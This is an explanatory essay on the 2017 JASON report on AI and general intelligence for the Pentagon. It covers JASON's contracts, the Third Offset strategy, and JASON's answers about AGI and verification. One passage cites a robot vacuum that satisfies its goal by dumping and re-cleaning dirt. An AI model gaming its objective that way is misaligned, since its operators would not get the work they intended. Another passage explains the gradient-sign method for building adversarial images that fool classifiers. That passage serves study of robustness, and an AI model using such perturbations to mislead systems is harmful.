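# The 2017 JASON report on AI and artificial general intelligence for the US Defense Department: origins and context

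## JASON and the defense research office that sponsored the study

In January 2017 JASON, a group of independent scientists who study technical questions for the US government, published a report on artificial intelligence for the Department of Defense. The Pentagon's research and engineering office had asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could perform any intellectual task a human can. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) mostly covers other topics. Three of its eight chapters deal with deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, while the direct answers to the office's four questions about AGI take up part of a two-page appendix. JASON chose its own members and reached its own conclusions. It also had a long-standing relationship with the office, which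 had saved it from closure fourteen years earlier.

### How JASON works

About 20 physicists, most of them theorists, formed JASON in January 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters in the aftermath of Sputnik. The name is not an acronym; Mildred Goldberger, the wife of a founding member, took it from the Greek myth. In *JASON past, present, and future*, the science writer Ann Finkbeiner (2011) described a group of 30 to 40 scientists, mostly eminent academics, all with top-secret clearances. Only half were physicists by then, and the members had included computer scientists since at least the end of the 1980s. JASON's management picks its new members, whereas the Pentagon chooses its other scientific advisers itself, often from the defense industry.

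JASON's members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to work on questions from five to ten government agencies. A question has to be specific, answerable and useful to the agency that asks it. The answer has to rest on technical argument, and JASON stays out of policy. JASON and the sponsor do some bargaining over the question beforehand. "We work with the sponsor to find the right study," Gerald Joyce, then the incoming head, told Finkbeiner. Sponsors said they go to JASON only when they really want the answer, so the office that sent it questions about AGI had reason to expect a blunt reply. In one earlier case, JASON concluded that an electric rail gun small enough to fit on a tank would require too many miracles, and the research and engineering office canceled the Army's program.

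JASON bills by the hour, and its sponsors pay through the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government. MITRE handles the administration and holds an umbrella contract, with a fixed ceiling and period, under which agencies place separate orders. One order covers the standing costs of travel, meetings and security, and each study has its own order. The umbrella contract that MITRE won in 2021 had a ceiling of about $47 million, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts. The contract that ran until 2019 had the same two kinds of order. The cost of the AI study is harder to establish because the contract number field on its documentation page is blank.

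### Two broken contracts and JASON's present status

JASON has twice lost its Pentagon contract. The first time, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and passed along the rest, told the group to admit three people DARPA had chosen. JASON refused, and DARPA ended the relationship. According to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002), after three months of uncertainty JASON was close to signing with the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, who oversaw the department's whole science and technology program. The director's title changed to Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, or ASD(R&E), in 2011, and that office sponsored the AI study.

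The second break came two years after the AI report, and this time the research and engineering office caused it. On March 28, 2019, contracting officer Sharon Hilton (2019) told MITRE in *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* that the office now needed only one study, on electronic warfare, so a new umbrella contract made no economic sense. An official told the Federation of American Scientists (2019) that without the umbrella contract, other agencies could no longer commission JASON studies. In April the Pentagon confirmed that it was ending the agreement but did not rule out using JASON again, according to Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019).

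The National Nuclear Security Administration, the Department of Energy agency responsible for nuclear weapons, temporarily took over the group. Congress then directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement, and the Federation of American Scientists (2019) noted that the under secretary for acquisition would probably manage it. The Pentagon complied slowly. It requested no money for JASON in the following budget, so the House added $3 million for overhead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. MITRE, the only bidder, won the replacement contract in early 2021.

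JASON is still active. Its *Plutonium Aging* (2026), dated March 25, 2026, summarizes a study ordered by Congress on how long the plutonium cores of US nuclear weapons will last. JASON found that the plutonium appears to be aging slowly and that the degradation so far does not call the weapons' present performance into question. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the NNSA tried to withhold even this unclassified summary, which became public without redactions in August.

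Contract records also indicate that JASON was still operating in 2026. HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026) lists an order worth up to $7.0 million for MITRE to manage JASON from March 2026 through February 2027. The umbrella contract was due to expire on August 27, 2026. In May, the Pentagon sought an organization to manage JASON after that date, in a notice preserved in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The notice specified at least four meetings a year and listed the membership as about 70 scholars, roughly double Finkbeiner's figure.

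### Who sponsored the AI study

The standard government documentation page at the front of the AI report lists the sponsor as "OSD ASDR&E", followed by "Basic Research Labs". OSD is the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Readers can identify three officials, each a step further down the hierarchy, from this page and the list of briefings in Appendix B.

Stephen Welby, the ASD(R&E) and in effect the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the study's first briefing on June 27, 2016, titled "Autonomy / Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Challenges". His concerns went well beyond basic research. In *DoD Research and Engineering* (Welby, 2016), his slides for an industry breakfast earlier that month, he presented a science and technology request of $12.5 billion and put learning machines first on the list of capabilities for the Third Offset strategy, the Pentagon's effort to regain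 a military advantage over Russia and China.

Robin Staffin directed the Basic Research Office within Welby's organization, and the documentation page lists him as the "responsible person". His official biography, *Dr. Robin Staffin*, credits him with oversight of all the department's basic research. However, shortly before he retired, he told Mitch Ambrose (2018), in *DOD Basic Research Director Offers Departing Reflections*, that the research arms of the Army, Navy and Air Force had a great deal of autonomy over what to fund. He said his office set overall priorities, dealt with the universities, and looked for gaps in the portfolio and overlap with other agencies. Defense Secretary Harold Brown, a physicist, had created the office in 1979. Staffin, a particle physicist, had learned how scientists could influence policy through groups like JASON from his doctoral adviser at Stanford, Sidney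 Drell.

The official closest to the study was David Han, associate director for basic research in machine intelligence and robotics. JASON calls him "sponsor" in the acknowledgments and thanks him for arranging the briefings. He spoke on the same day as Welby. His talk was titled "JASON Study on Artificial General Intelligence", while Welby's was about autonomy and AI. The titles suggest that interest in general intelligence was stronger at Han's level than at Welby's, though two titles are weak evidence.

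None of these people wrote the report. Readers outside JASON cannot tell from the document who did, because the author field on the documentation page is blank and the text uses a collective "we". The only name on the cover is Richard Potember's, listed with a MITRE e-mail address and the word "Contact", which does not show that he was the author. The term "responsible person" on the documentation page does not mean author either. In JASON's *S&T for National Security* (2009), an earlier study for the same office, the person listed in that field is Alan Shaffer, then the office's principal deputy director. Shaffer later wrote a cover memorandum describing that study as one outside perspective among several.

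### Basic research and the limits it set

That earlier study is the best guide to the Basic Research Office's purpose. The Pentagon divides its research and development funding into seven budget activities, and the first, known as "6.1", is basic research. The official definition, which JASON reproduced, describes 6.1 work as the study of fundamental phenomena, without specific applications in mind, in fields that bear on long-term national security. The next category, 6.2 or applied research, is the search for ways to meet a recognized need.

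Of the $12.5 billion that Welby presented for fiscal year 2017, $2.1 billion was for basic research, $4.8 billion for applied research, and $5.6 billion for advanced technology development. According to Ambrose, actual investment in basic research that year was $2.3 billion, and a substantial part of it went to universities.

In 2008 the research and engineering office had asked JASON how it should organize this 6.1 work. Steven Koonin directed the study. The 25 members who took part relied mostly on their own decades of experience, according to JASON's own slide summary, *S & T For National Security*. They collected no systematic data, but they did talk to officials, including Staffin. They concluded that important parts of the program were "broken" in a way that more money would not repair, and that a significant share of 6.1 funds was going to applied work. Jones (2010) noted in *Defense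 R&D ‘broken,’ says JASON report* that the text became public only after the Federation of American Scientists filed a Freedom of Information Act request and appealed a partial refusal.

The office still had some reason to welcome the criticism, since JASON wanted it to have more power over the armed services' research budgets. Staffin checked the charge about applied work by reviewing the portfolio for a 2012 study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. He was reassured that basic research money was, on the whole, paying for basic research. So when the same office asked JASON about AI in 2016, it already knew that the group would criticize its sponsors.

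The 6.1 label also determined which briefings JASON received, because JASON took it to mean unclassified basic research. The budget definition does not mention secrecy, but this reading was reasonable because a 2010 Pentagon memorandum had reaffirmed that fundamental research should stay unclassified, with rare exceptions. All the briefings were unclassified, and most came from academics. JASON received none on the department's development work or its "programs of record", the established programs through which the Pentagon develops and buys equipment.

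This restriction came with the assignment. JASON's members had security clearances, and Finkbeiner estimated that between half and three-quarters of its studies were classified. The effect shows in the footnotes. For examples of military systems with some autonomy, JASON cited a manufacturer's web page for the Navy's X-47B unmanned aircraft, a newspaper article and a DARPA page for the Sea Hunter unmanned ship, and Wikipedia for a South Korean sentry robot. The report is therefore a good source on what academic and commercial researchers could do in 2016, but a poor one on what the Pentagon was building. The restriction may also help explain why AGI was on the agenda. An office that funds research with no application in view can take an interest in a distant goal that a weapons program could not justify.

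### AI, AGI and deep learning as JASON defined them

JASON gave two definitions of AI. The loose one is "intelligence exhibited by machines". The working one is the research done by computer scientists who identify with one or more of these subfields: computer vision, natural language processing, robotics, search and planning, multi-agent systems, social media analysis, and knowledge representation and reasoning. Machine learning supplies the mathematical and statistical foundation for all of them. JASON treated AGI as a small research area within AI, with few researchers and little funding, that aims to build a machine that can do any task a human might do. In the body of the report, JASON added a further condition, the capacity to sustain long-term goals and intent. This is a different property from generality, since a machine could conceivably answer any question without having goals of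 its own.

The report covers deep learning in much more detail. An artificial neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds a constant $b$, which gives $z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. It then applies a non-linear function to $z$, most commonly $\max(0, z)$, and sends the result to the next layer. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear transformation, and the extra depth would achieve nothing. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the network gives the desired outputs for a large set of examples. The basic ideas were in place by the 1980s, but JASON attributes the revolution after 2010 to the arrival of large labeled data sets and graphics processors fast enough to train on them.

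JASON's conclusions depended partly on these definitions. If AGI is a small specialty with its own researchers, deep learning can transform AI without advancing AGI, and JASON did write that it saw no sign of a revolution in AGI to match the one in AI. The separation is harder to maintain if AGI is a level of ability, as JASON partly acknowledged. It discussed a street scene in which a computer vision system could identify a person playing an accordion but could not tell whether a passer-by was about to put money in the player's tip bag. Although the second task seems to require general intelligence, JASON saw no clear line between the two abilities and thought that, with a large enough data set of human actions, deep learning might one day do the second as well.

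## What the Third Offset strategy wanted from AI

The Basic Research Office asked JASON about artificial general intelligence, but the Pentagon's most senior officials had a more immediate use for AI. They believed that Russia and China had nearly caught up with the American way of fighting a conventional war, and that AI could restore the lead by making networks of sensors and weapons faster. The main advocate of this approach, the Third Offset strategy, was Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. Stephen Welby, whose office sponsored the JASON study, presented the strategy to Congress and industry.

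### The first two offsets

In *Third Offset Technology Strategy*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on April 12, Welby (2016) defined an offset strategy as a way to compensate for a disadvantage by shifting the competition to an area where the United States is stronger. For example, a country facing a larger tank army looks for a weapon or a way of fighting that makes those tanks less effective, instead of building more tanks of its own.

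The United States had pursued two earlier offset strategies during the Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union and its allies had far larger armies in Europe than NATO. Military planners told President Eisenhower that NATO would need 92 divisions to deter them by conventional means, according to Work in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016). Eisenhower thought this too expensive and relied on battlefield nuclear weapons instead. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had matched the United States in strategic nuclear weapons. Using even a small nuclear weapon then risked an exchange that would devastate both countries, so the threat to use one was no longer credible.

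The second offset relied on conventional weapons accurate enough to do much of what nuclear weapons were meant to do. It combined precision-guided weapons, sensors that could find targets far behind the front, and communications that linked the two. Work called this combination a battle network and traced the idea to Britain's air defenses in the Second World War. Radar and lookouts reported incoming bombers, commanders in underground posts decided where to respond, and fighters and antiaircraft guns attacked the bombers. According to Work, the Soviet General Staff had concluded by 1984 that American guided weapons could stop an invasion without nuclear ones. Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) were more cautious in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study. They pointed out that no Soviet invasion ever tested either offset, so nobody can prove that either one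 worked.

### Why Work and Welby wanted a third

Advocates of a third offset argued that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the second. Welby told the Senate that potential adversaries had spent more than two decades studying how the United States fought, and that Russia's operations in Syria showed capabilities similar to American ones. *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017) contains the deputy secretary's fullest list of the problems. Most American forces are at home, so an adversary fighting near its own borders starts with an advantage in time and numbers. Russia and China could now build battle networks nearly as good as the American ones and fire guided weapons as far. They had also invested heavily in cyberattack, jamming and anti-satellite weapons that could disable the American networks.

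Work's most vivid evidence came from the war in eastern Ukraine. On December 14, 2015, he told the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans they came under concentrated artillery fire within minutes of using their radios (Work, 2015, *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*). He added that the United States had concentrated on the Middle East for the previous 14 years.

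Work wanted AI because, when two sides have similar networks, the one that can observe, decide and act faster has the advantage. He gave the example of seven missiles fired at a group of ships. One missile flies high, watches the defenses and reports anything unfamiliar. A learning machine works out a response and passes it to the mission commander, who changes the software of the next seven missiles before they launch. The second salvo is more effective than the first, even though the missiles themselves are no better. A study by the Defense Science Board had persuaded Work that AI and autonomy were the place to start. He admitted that many people in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could perfect such a network or protect it from attack.

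Work did not expect AI to give the United States a lasting lead, because commercial companies were driving its progress and every competitor would have access to it. The United States could only try to stay ahead of fast imitators. He hoped its people would give it an advantage. He argued that American commanders would use machines as advisers, while authoritarian governments, which distrust their subordinates, would try to automate everything. He called this a hypothesis, and his evidence for it was thin, consisting of the Soviet Union's plans for a fully automated network and a Russian general's prediction of fully robotic units.

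### The five areas

The Third Offset strategy publicly began on November 15, 2014, when Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a Defense Innovation Initiative that he expected to grow into a third offset strategy. It never had an official text. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Strategy and Implementation* (2016), Welby said that the strategy was not a document kept "in a drawer somewhere in the Pentagon". The term described the capabilities that the department hoped to gain from new technology, prototypes and war games. The closest thing to a definition is therefore the list of five areas in Work's December 2015 speech.

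*Learning systems* find patterns in large amounts of data or make decisions faster than a person can. Work mentioned Iron Dome, the Israeli air defense system, which does not fire at rockets that are going to land on empty ground. Predicting where a rocket will land requires no learning, so two DARPA programs, ARC and BLADE, were better examples. Pilots used to bring unfamiliar enemy signals home for specialists to analyze. With the new programs, the aircraft's equipment would learn to counter the signals during the mission.

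In *human-machine collaboration*, software supplies information and a person decides. Work's model was a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and machines. He also pointed to the helmet worn by F-35 fighter pilots, which combines data from all around the aircraft into one display.

*Assisted human operations* meant equipment for individual soldiers, such as wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. Work distinguished this from "enhanced" operations, which alter the human body. He said adversaries were pursuing enhancement and that this frightened him.

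*Human-machine combat teaming* pairs crews with unmanned vehicles that carry out part of the operation. The Army had already designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to work together, and the Navy had done the same with its P-8 patrol aircraft and Triton drone.

*Networked weapons* coordinate with one another even when an enemy disrupts their communications. Work's example was the Small Diameter Bomb, which the Pentagon was modifying to operate without GPS, though this illustrates resistance to jamming more than autonomy.

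Much of this equipment already existed in 2015. The examples fit JASON's later judgment that none of the five areas depended on advances in AGI.

### How the list reached JASON

JASON credited its version of the list to a briefing by Welby. The report's wording differs slightly from that of Work's speech.

| Work, December 2015 | Welby, testimony, April 2016 | Welby, slides, June 2016 | JASON, January 2017 |
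|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous deep learning systems | Autonomous learning systems | Autonomous learning systems | Autonomous learning systems |
| Human-machine collaboration | Human-machine collaboration | Human-machine collaborative decision making | Human-machine collaborative decision making |
| Assisted human operations | Assisted human operations | Assisted human operations | Assisted human operations |
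| Human-machine combat teaming | Manned-unmanned combat teaming | Manned-unmanned system operations | Collaboration between manned and unmanned platforms |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Semi-autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons |

Welby briefed JASON less than four weeks after he presented these slides. JASON's wording follows the slides where they differ from the testimony, so he probably showed JASON the same slide or a similar one.

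The change in the last row could matter a great deal, because a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. But it probably does not reflect a change of policy between April and June. Work had used both terms in the same speech, calling the weapons "semi-autonomous" when he introduced them and "autonomous" when he summed up. He was using "autonomous" loosely. At Brookings in December 2016, he described an autonomous weapon as one that receives a prioritized list of permitted targets from a human commander. JASON nevertheless received the stronger term, and warned in its report that talk of "autonomous weapons" could confuse the public.

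### What the money paid for

The budget request for fiscal year 2017 included $3.6 billion for the Third Offset, and the Pentagon's five-year plan included $18 billion. Welby called these sums relatively modest. The department's whole five-year program was about $3 trillion, according to Work, so the strategy accounted for about 0.6 percent of it.

AI was less prominent in the budget than in the speeches, at least in the part the Pentagon made public. Nearly $3 billion of the $18 billion was for human-machine teaming, collaborative decision making and the replacement of complex systems with many cheaper ones that work together. A further $1.7 billion was for cyber and electronic warfare, including systems that learn to counter unfamiliar threats. More than $6 billion was for strike and air-combat weapons and for undersea warfare. The six public categories add up to about $12 billion, and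 Welby said many of the capabilities were classified, so the true share for AI may have been different. When Senator Deb Fischer, the subcommittee's chairman, asked Welby what the Pentagon was doing differently, he began with hypersonic weapons.

None of this money was for the research that JASON reviewed. Welby said the figures covered only prototypes, experiments and demonstrations, and excluded the department's core science and technology programs. Basic research had a separate budget request. Arati Prabhakar, the head of DARPA, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the strategy had not significantly changed how her agency started programs, but had made the armed services more willing to take up the results.

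### Whether Work separated narrow from general AI

Work did distinguish narrow AI from general AI, although he seldom used the technical terms while in office. He did so most clearly in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, a speech he gave in Brussels in the spring of 2016. He described cruise control and the warning a car gives when it backs toward an obstacle as "narrow AI", because the driver has delegated one limited task to the machine. After adding self-parking cars to the list, he said "that's all we're talking about here". Instead of discussing general AI, he said the aim was not to create Terminator or Skynet, the killer robot and the hostile machine intelligence of the *Terminator* films.

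He referred to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by name in October 2018, after he had left the Pentagon. According to Defense One (2018), he told a conference that Skynet and Terminators were what "you would call an artificial general intelligence-type weapon", whereas the military wanted narrow systems that could choose among courses of action to complete an assigned task. This matches what he had said in 2016, but it does not show that he was thinking about AGI as a research field when JASON began its study.

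At Brookings he said that the Pentagon could conceive of delegating authority to a machine only where speed was critical, as in cyber defense, electronic warfare and missile defense. The Navy's Aegis system had been able to shoot down incoming missiles automatically since 1986. He said a human would make every offensive decision to kill. In his interview with Eliason he called military robotics a "20- or 30-year journey" and said he did not think the United States would ever build a completely autonomous robot that used lethal force. These plans call for machines that carry out goals set by people, and do not require the independent goals that JASON associated with AGI.

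### Doubts and the strategy's end

Members of Congress liked the aim but questioned the substance and the timing. Fischer complained that officials kept to "abstract ideas" and asked for details. Joe Wilson, the chairman of a House subcommittee, feared the effort was "too little too late". In the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year 2017 Science and Technology Programs* (2016), he said major initiatives begun at the end of an administration might not survive a new president's priorities. When Fischer raised the change of administration two months later, Welby answered that the strategy was "not driven by personality" and that any new team would face the same competitors.

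Work's team started many demonstrations without budgeting for their later years, so that the next administration could choose which to continue. Pentagon leaders briefed Donald Trump's transition team on the strategy soon after the 2016 election. Work said afterward that "we are not arrogant enough or smart enough" to be sure that the strategy was the answer (Mitchell, 2016).

Wilson was right about the name. According to Gentile and colleagues, the new defense secretary, James Mattis, accepted much of the strategy's thinking but dropped the label. The strategy had also depended more on individual officials than Welby acknowledged. After Work left in July 2017, his successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired its steering panel only once, and the panel met for the last time in June or July 2018.

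The Third Offset's ideas lasted longer. The 2018 National Defense Strategy treated competition with China and Russia as the Pentagon's main concern and counted AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Gentile and colleagues consider this the Third Offset's main success, though they don't go so far as to call the Third Offset the direct cause, and much of their evidence comes from interviews with people who had worked on it. One of them, Kathryn Harris, traced the Pentagon's Joint AI Center to the single panel meeting that Shanahan chaired, where he heard about Project Maven, an effort to analyze drone video with machine learning. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which found new uses for existing weapons, also survived. Officials tried to move it into DARPA in 2019, but Congress refused and placed it under the deputy secretary.

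## What the sponsor asked about general intelligence and what JASON answered

Robert Work wanted machines that carry out limited tasks set by people, but the research office asked JASON about machines with general intelligence. In Appendix A, JASON printed the office's statement of work, the written request for the study, and answered each question in a few lines. JASON accepted much of the office's description of the problem but did not agree that the Pentagon needed AGI to solve it.

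### The argument for AGI

The office made its case in a single paragraph, which has four steps:

1. Existing robots work reasonably well, but only in structured and narrow settings. The office's examples were marine survey robots, self-driving cars, home vacuum cleaners and planetary probes.
2. The settings that matter most to the military are unstructured, open and uncertain, and existing robots cope badly with them.
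3. A machine that can work in many settings, physical or cyber, and deal with both friendly and hostile agents needs general intelligence.
4. The Pentagon must therefore develop "the science base" for AGI.

The office gave no evidence for the claim that versatile machines need general intelligence, although its argument depends on it. Better sensors, more training data or a human supervisor might also help a robot cope with a wider range of conditions.

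The office wrote that most researchers take general intelligence to consist of acquiring knowledge, representing it, reasoning, and communicating with other intelligent agents. JASON's definition set a higher standard, since a machine could have all four abilities to some degree and still be unable to do everything a human can.

Arguments of this form are common in Pentagon research funding. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied 7,187 documents from Pentagon grant calls issued between 2007 and 2023. They described a recurring "one small problem" caveat, in which officials praise the progress of a military technology, name a remaining problem, and use it to justify more research. They also found that calls for basic research often mention battlefield uses, even when they quote the official definition of it as research with no specific application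 in mind. The statement of work fits both patterns, though it asked for advice rather than research proposals.

The statement of work does not use the terms "deep learning" or "neural network." In the report's introduction, however, JASON summarized a much broader assignment: describing the technologies behind AI's recent advances, explaining how they might or might not relate to AGI, and identifying a special role for the Pentagon in basic research. JASON and its sponsor may have agreed on this in conversation, since JASON usually negotiates the question with sponsors, but the report contains no record of such an agreement.

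### The briefings

JASON heard 17 talks in 2016, seven on June 27, six on June 28 and four on July 6. Stephen Welby and David Han, officials of the sponsor, gave two of them. Four speakers came from other defense research bodies: DARPA, the Army Research Laboratory, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The National Science Foundation and Google sent one speaker each, and the other nine were university researchers.

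Seven of the briefings had titles about general or human-level intelligence. Besides Han's, they included Kenneth Forbus's "Software Social Organisms: A Path to Human-Level AI", Honglak Lee's "Deep Learning and General Intelligence" and Stuart Russell's "Prospects for General Intelligence". That is a large share for a small field, but Han arranged the briefings, so the program probably reflects the sponsor's interests more than the state of the field.

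The final report's title names AI first and AGI second, while the title of Han's talk named only AGI. This suggests that the scope of the study changed, but Han may have been using a working title.

JASON wrote that the speakers had shaped its perspective but were not responsible for its findings. It took illustrations from Peter Norvig of Google, Jitendra Malik of Berkeley and a DARPA briefing. None of their talks had "general intelligence" in the title.

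### Knowledge, reasoning and the user

The office first asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge in a general way. It had in mind varied sources of information, learning algorithms, "tools for knowledge engineering", and architectures that organize knowledge for inference. JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no." It said recent progress was enormous and useful in many areas, but AI was still advancing one domain at a time.

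JASON's best example was the game of Go. A 1997 *New York Times* article predicted that a computer's victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming "as good as the real thing". Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 by combining neural networks with a massive search through possible moves, but JASON saw no breakthrough in general machine cognition behind the victory. The example also shows a weakness in JASON's answer, because JASON itself found that each success of AI shifts the boundary between AI and AGI. If people stop treating a task as a test of general intelligence once a machine can do it, no series of successes will change the answer from "no" to "yes".

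The wording of the question favored older methods. Knowledge engineering means getting rules from human experts and writing them into a program, as the builders of expert systems did in the 1980s. In deep learning, by contrast, engineers give a network plain lists of numbers and let it find the structure in the data. JASON included capturing expert judgment in a list of areas "not poised to leap forward", along with computation on complex symbolic data and systems modeled on biological cognition, though it admitted that the list was subjective. So the office was asking for breakthroughs partly in methods that JASON thought had stalled.

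The office's second question was whether researchers could now create elements of general intelligence for reasoning, planning and problem solving in large, uncertain and open domains. JASON replied that deep learning already worked in some partially known, open domains, "most notably self-driving vehicles in urban settings", and that this progress had not come from elements of general intelligence. The office had listed self-driving cars among the robots that work only in narrow settings, whereas JASON used them as its main example of success in an open one.

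The third question was whether scientists understood the neuroscience of social cognition, meaning how people make sense of one another, well enough to design systems that users would trust and to let machines represent their users' goals, plans and perspective. JASON's whole answer on trust was "No." It saw "considerable potential" in the second use, as it did in other kinds of human-machine collaboration, but referred the office to its warnings about engineering quality.

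That second reply does not quite answer the sponsor's question of whether the science was already sufficient. JASON wrote that its detailed answers were implicit in the main text, but no chapter deals with neuroscience. The closest the report comes to an answer is a remark that some drivers turn off smart cruise control because it annoys them, even though it works well technically. JASON concluded that designers get an interface right through trial, error and redesign.

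### Verification, the "ilities" and the panda

The office's last question was about safety and cited the "Open Letter on Artificial Intelligence", which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and to avoid potential pitfalls. More than 70 researchers had signed by January 11, 2015, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the institute's page for the letter, puts the later total at more than 8,000. Russell, Norvig and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main AI researchers' association, signed the letter, so JASON could discuss the question with three of the people whose concerns the office was citing.

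The office asked whether anyone could trust such agents to perform correctly, and whether engineers could verify and validate them with enough "security and control" to ensure that they do what people want. This closely follows the research agenda attached to the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the problem into four parts:

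- *Verification* is proof that a system satisfies its formal requirements.
- *Validity* means that a system which meets those requirements has no unwanted behavior.
- *Security* protects the system from deliberate manipulation.
- *Control* lets people correct the system after it has started to operate.

Their example of a failure of validity is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. The robot can meet the requirement perfectly by repeatedly dumping out its dirt and cleaning it up again.

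JASON replied that verification and validation of AI agents were "at present, immature", and that the Pentagon had a considerable opportunity to help turn AI into a true engineering discipline. It grouped these problems with others as "ilities", which are engineering qualities such as reliability, maintainability and verifiability. JASON followed a 1990 paper by the software engineer Mary Shaw in describing how a field develops from a craft into a commercial practice based on trial and error, and then into professional engineering based on science. It placed deep learning early in the commercial stage.

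JASON thought deep learning might be unusually hard to bring to the last stage. Engineers can write the code for a neural network with ordinary professional methods, but the network's behavior also depends on millions or billions of learned weights, which vary with the training data, the order of that data and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job will probably give different outputs on unusual inputs, and nobody can work out from the weights how either will respond to every possible input.

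Its illustration was a photograph of a panda, which a network identified correctly with 57.7 percent confidence. After researchers added a faint pattern that looks like random noise, a person would still see the same panda, but the network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

The image comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who computed the pattern with a short formula:

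$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $J$ a measure of the network's error. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for every value in the image, whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the error. The formula uses only that direction, and moves each value by the same tiny amount, $\epsilon$, whichever way raises the error. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary digital image can record.

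Such small changes can have a large effect because there are many of them. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the changes all push the output in the same direction and shift it by $\epsilon m n$. JASON's example, a color image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, has three million values. If $\epsilon$ is 0.007, the output shifts by 21,000 times $m$, though no single value changes visibly.

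JASON and its source explained the panda error differently. JASON blamed the intricate geometry of data in spaces with millions of dimensions, where it thought there would "always be pockets" that a network misclassifies. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks fail because they behave too much like simple linear models, a problem that better training can reduce. When they trained a network on altered images of handwritten digits, its error rate on such images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. JASON left this result out of its discussion of the panda, which made the weakness look more permanent than its source did. But the training did not solve the problem, and the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4 percent.

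JASON also described the pattern as the most direct route from "panda" to "gibbon", but the formula only makes the right answer less likely. It does not target any particular wrong answer, and the network happened to output "gibbon".

The example was still relevant to a military sponsor, because someone has to compute the pattern on purpose and the Pentagon has adversaries with a reason to do it. JASON thought commercial users might tolerate such mistakes but the Pentagon probably could not. It suggested making neural networks one part of a larger system in which other components supervise them, and it wanted the Pentagon's testers to look for failures outside the range of expected behavior.

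### Do versatile machines need general intelligence?

JASON rejected the claim that machines need general intelligence to cope with military settings, though it did not dispute that those settings are difficult. Its two main reasons for rejecting it were that none of the five Third Offset areas depended on future advances in AGI and that self-driving cars had advanced without AGI.

The judgment about the Third Offset is sound, but it does not fully answer the office's argument. Work's list described capabilities Pentagon leaders wanted soon. The office was asking about versatile machines for open settings, a longer-term goal that is better suited to basic research.

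The example of self-driving cars is weaker, because JASON contradicted itself about them. In the executive summary, it wrote that deep learning had made self-driving vehicles practical and that policy now limited them more than technology did. In the chapter on military uses, it wrote that autonomous ground vehicles would require "at least a decade of challenging work" and that self-driving cars, after millions of hours of experiments and training on the road, were only now becoming acceptable in "benign environments".

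Part of the difference arises because JASON expected the military to demand tougher performance on battlefields than city streets require. But most of the difficulties it listed were civilian: snow, misleading lane markings from construction, careless children and windblown garbage cans. If self-driving cars could not yet handle these reliably, technology was still a serious obstacle, and the office had good grounds for listing the cars among the machines that work best in structured settings.

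A weaker form of JASON's position still holds. JASON attributed the decade of work to difficult engineering and to research on how a machine can follow a complex tree of possibilities, and it never suggested that AGI was necessary. It expected driver assistance to arrive before full autonomy, perhaps as convoys in which only the first truck has a driver. Even convoys have to handle problems such as a flat tire or a traffic light that changes when half the trucks have passed. JASON observed that meeting 80 percent of a need is sometimes enough for a commercial product, but many military uses also require the other 20 percent. The cars of 2016 could not show whether engineering without general intelligence would meet that remaining 20 percent.

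### JASON's advice

JASON made six recommendations to the Pentagon's leaders but didn't specify funding amounts for any of them. It advised a "modest" portfolio in AGI because it judged that AGI was not advancing rapidly. It called the use of AI to augment human performance "much more promising" and said this work deserved significant support.

This reasoning favors fields that are already making progress, which is debatable advice for an office that funds basic research. JASON pointed out that neural networks had long been a backwater before they became the most successful part of AI. A funder following this reasoning in the 1990s would have given them little. But most neglected fields stay neglected, and JASON did recommend keeping some funding for AGI.

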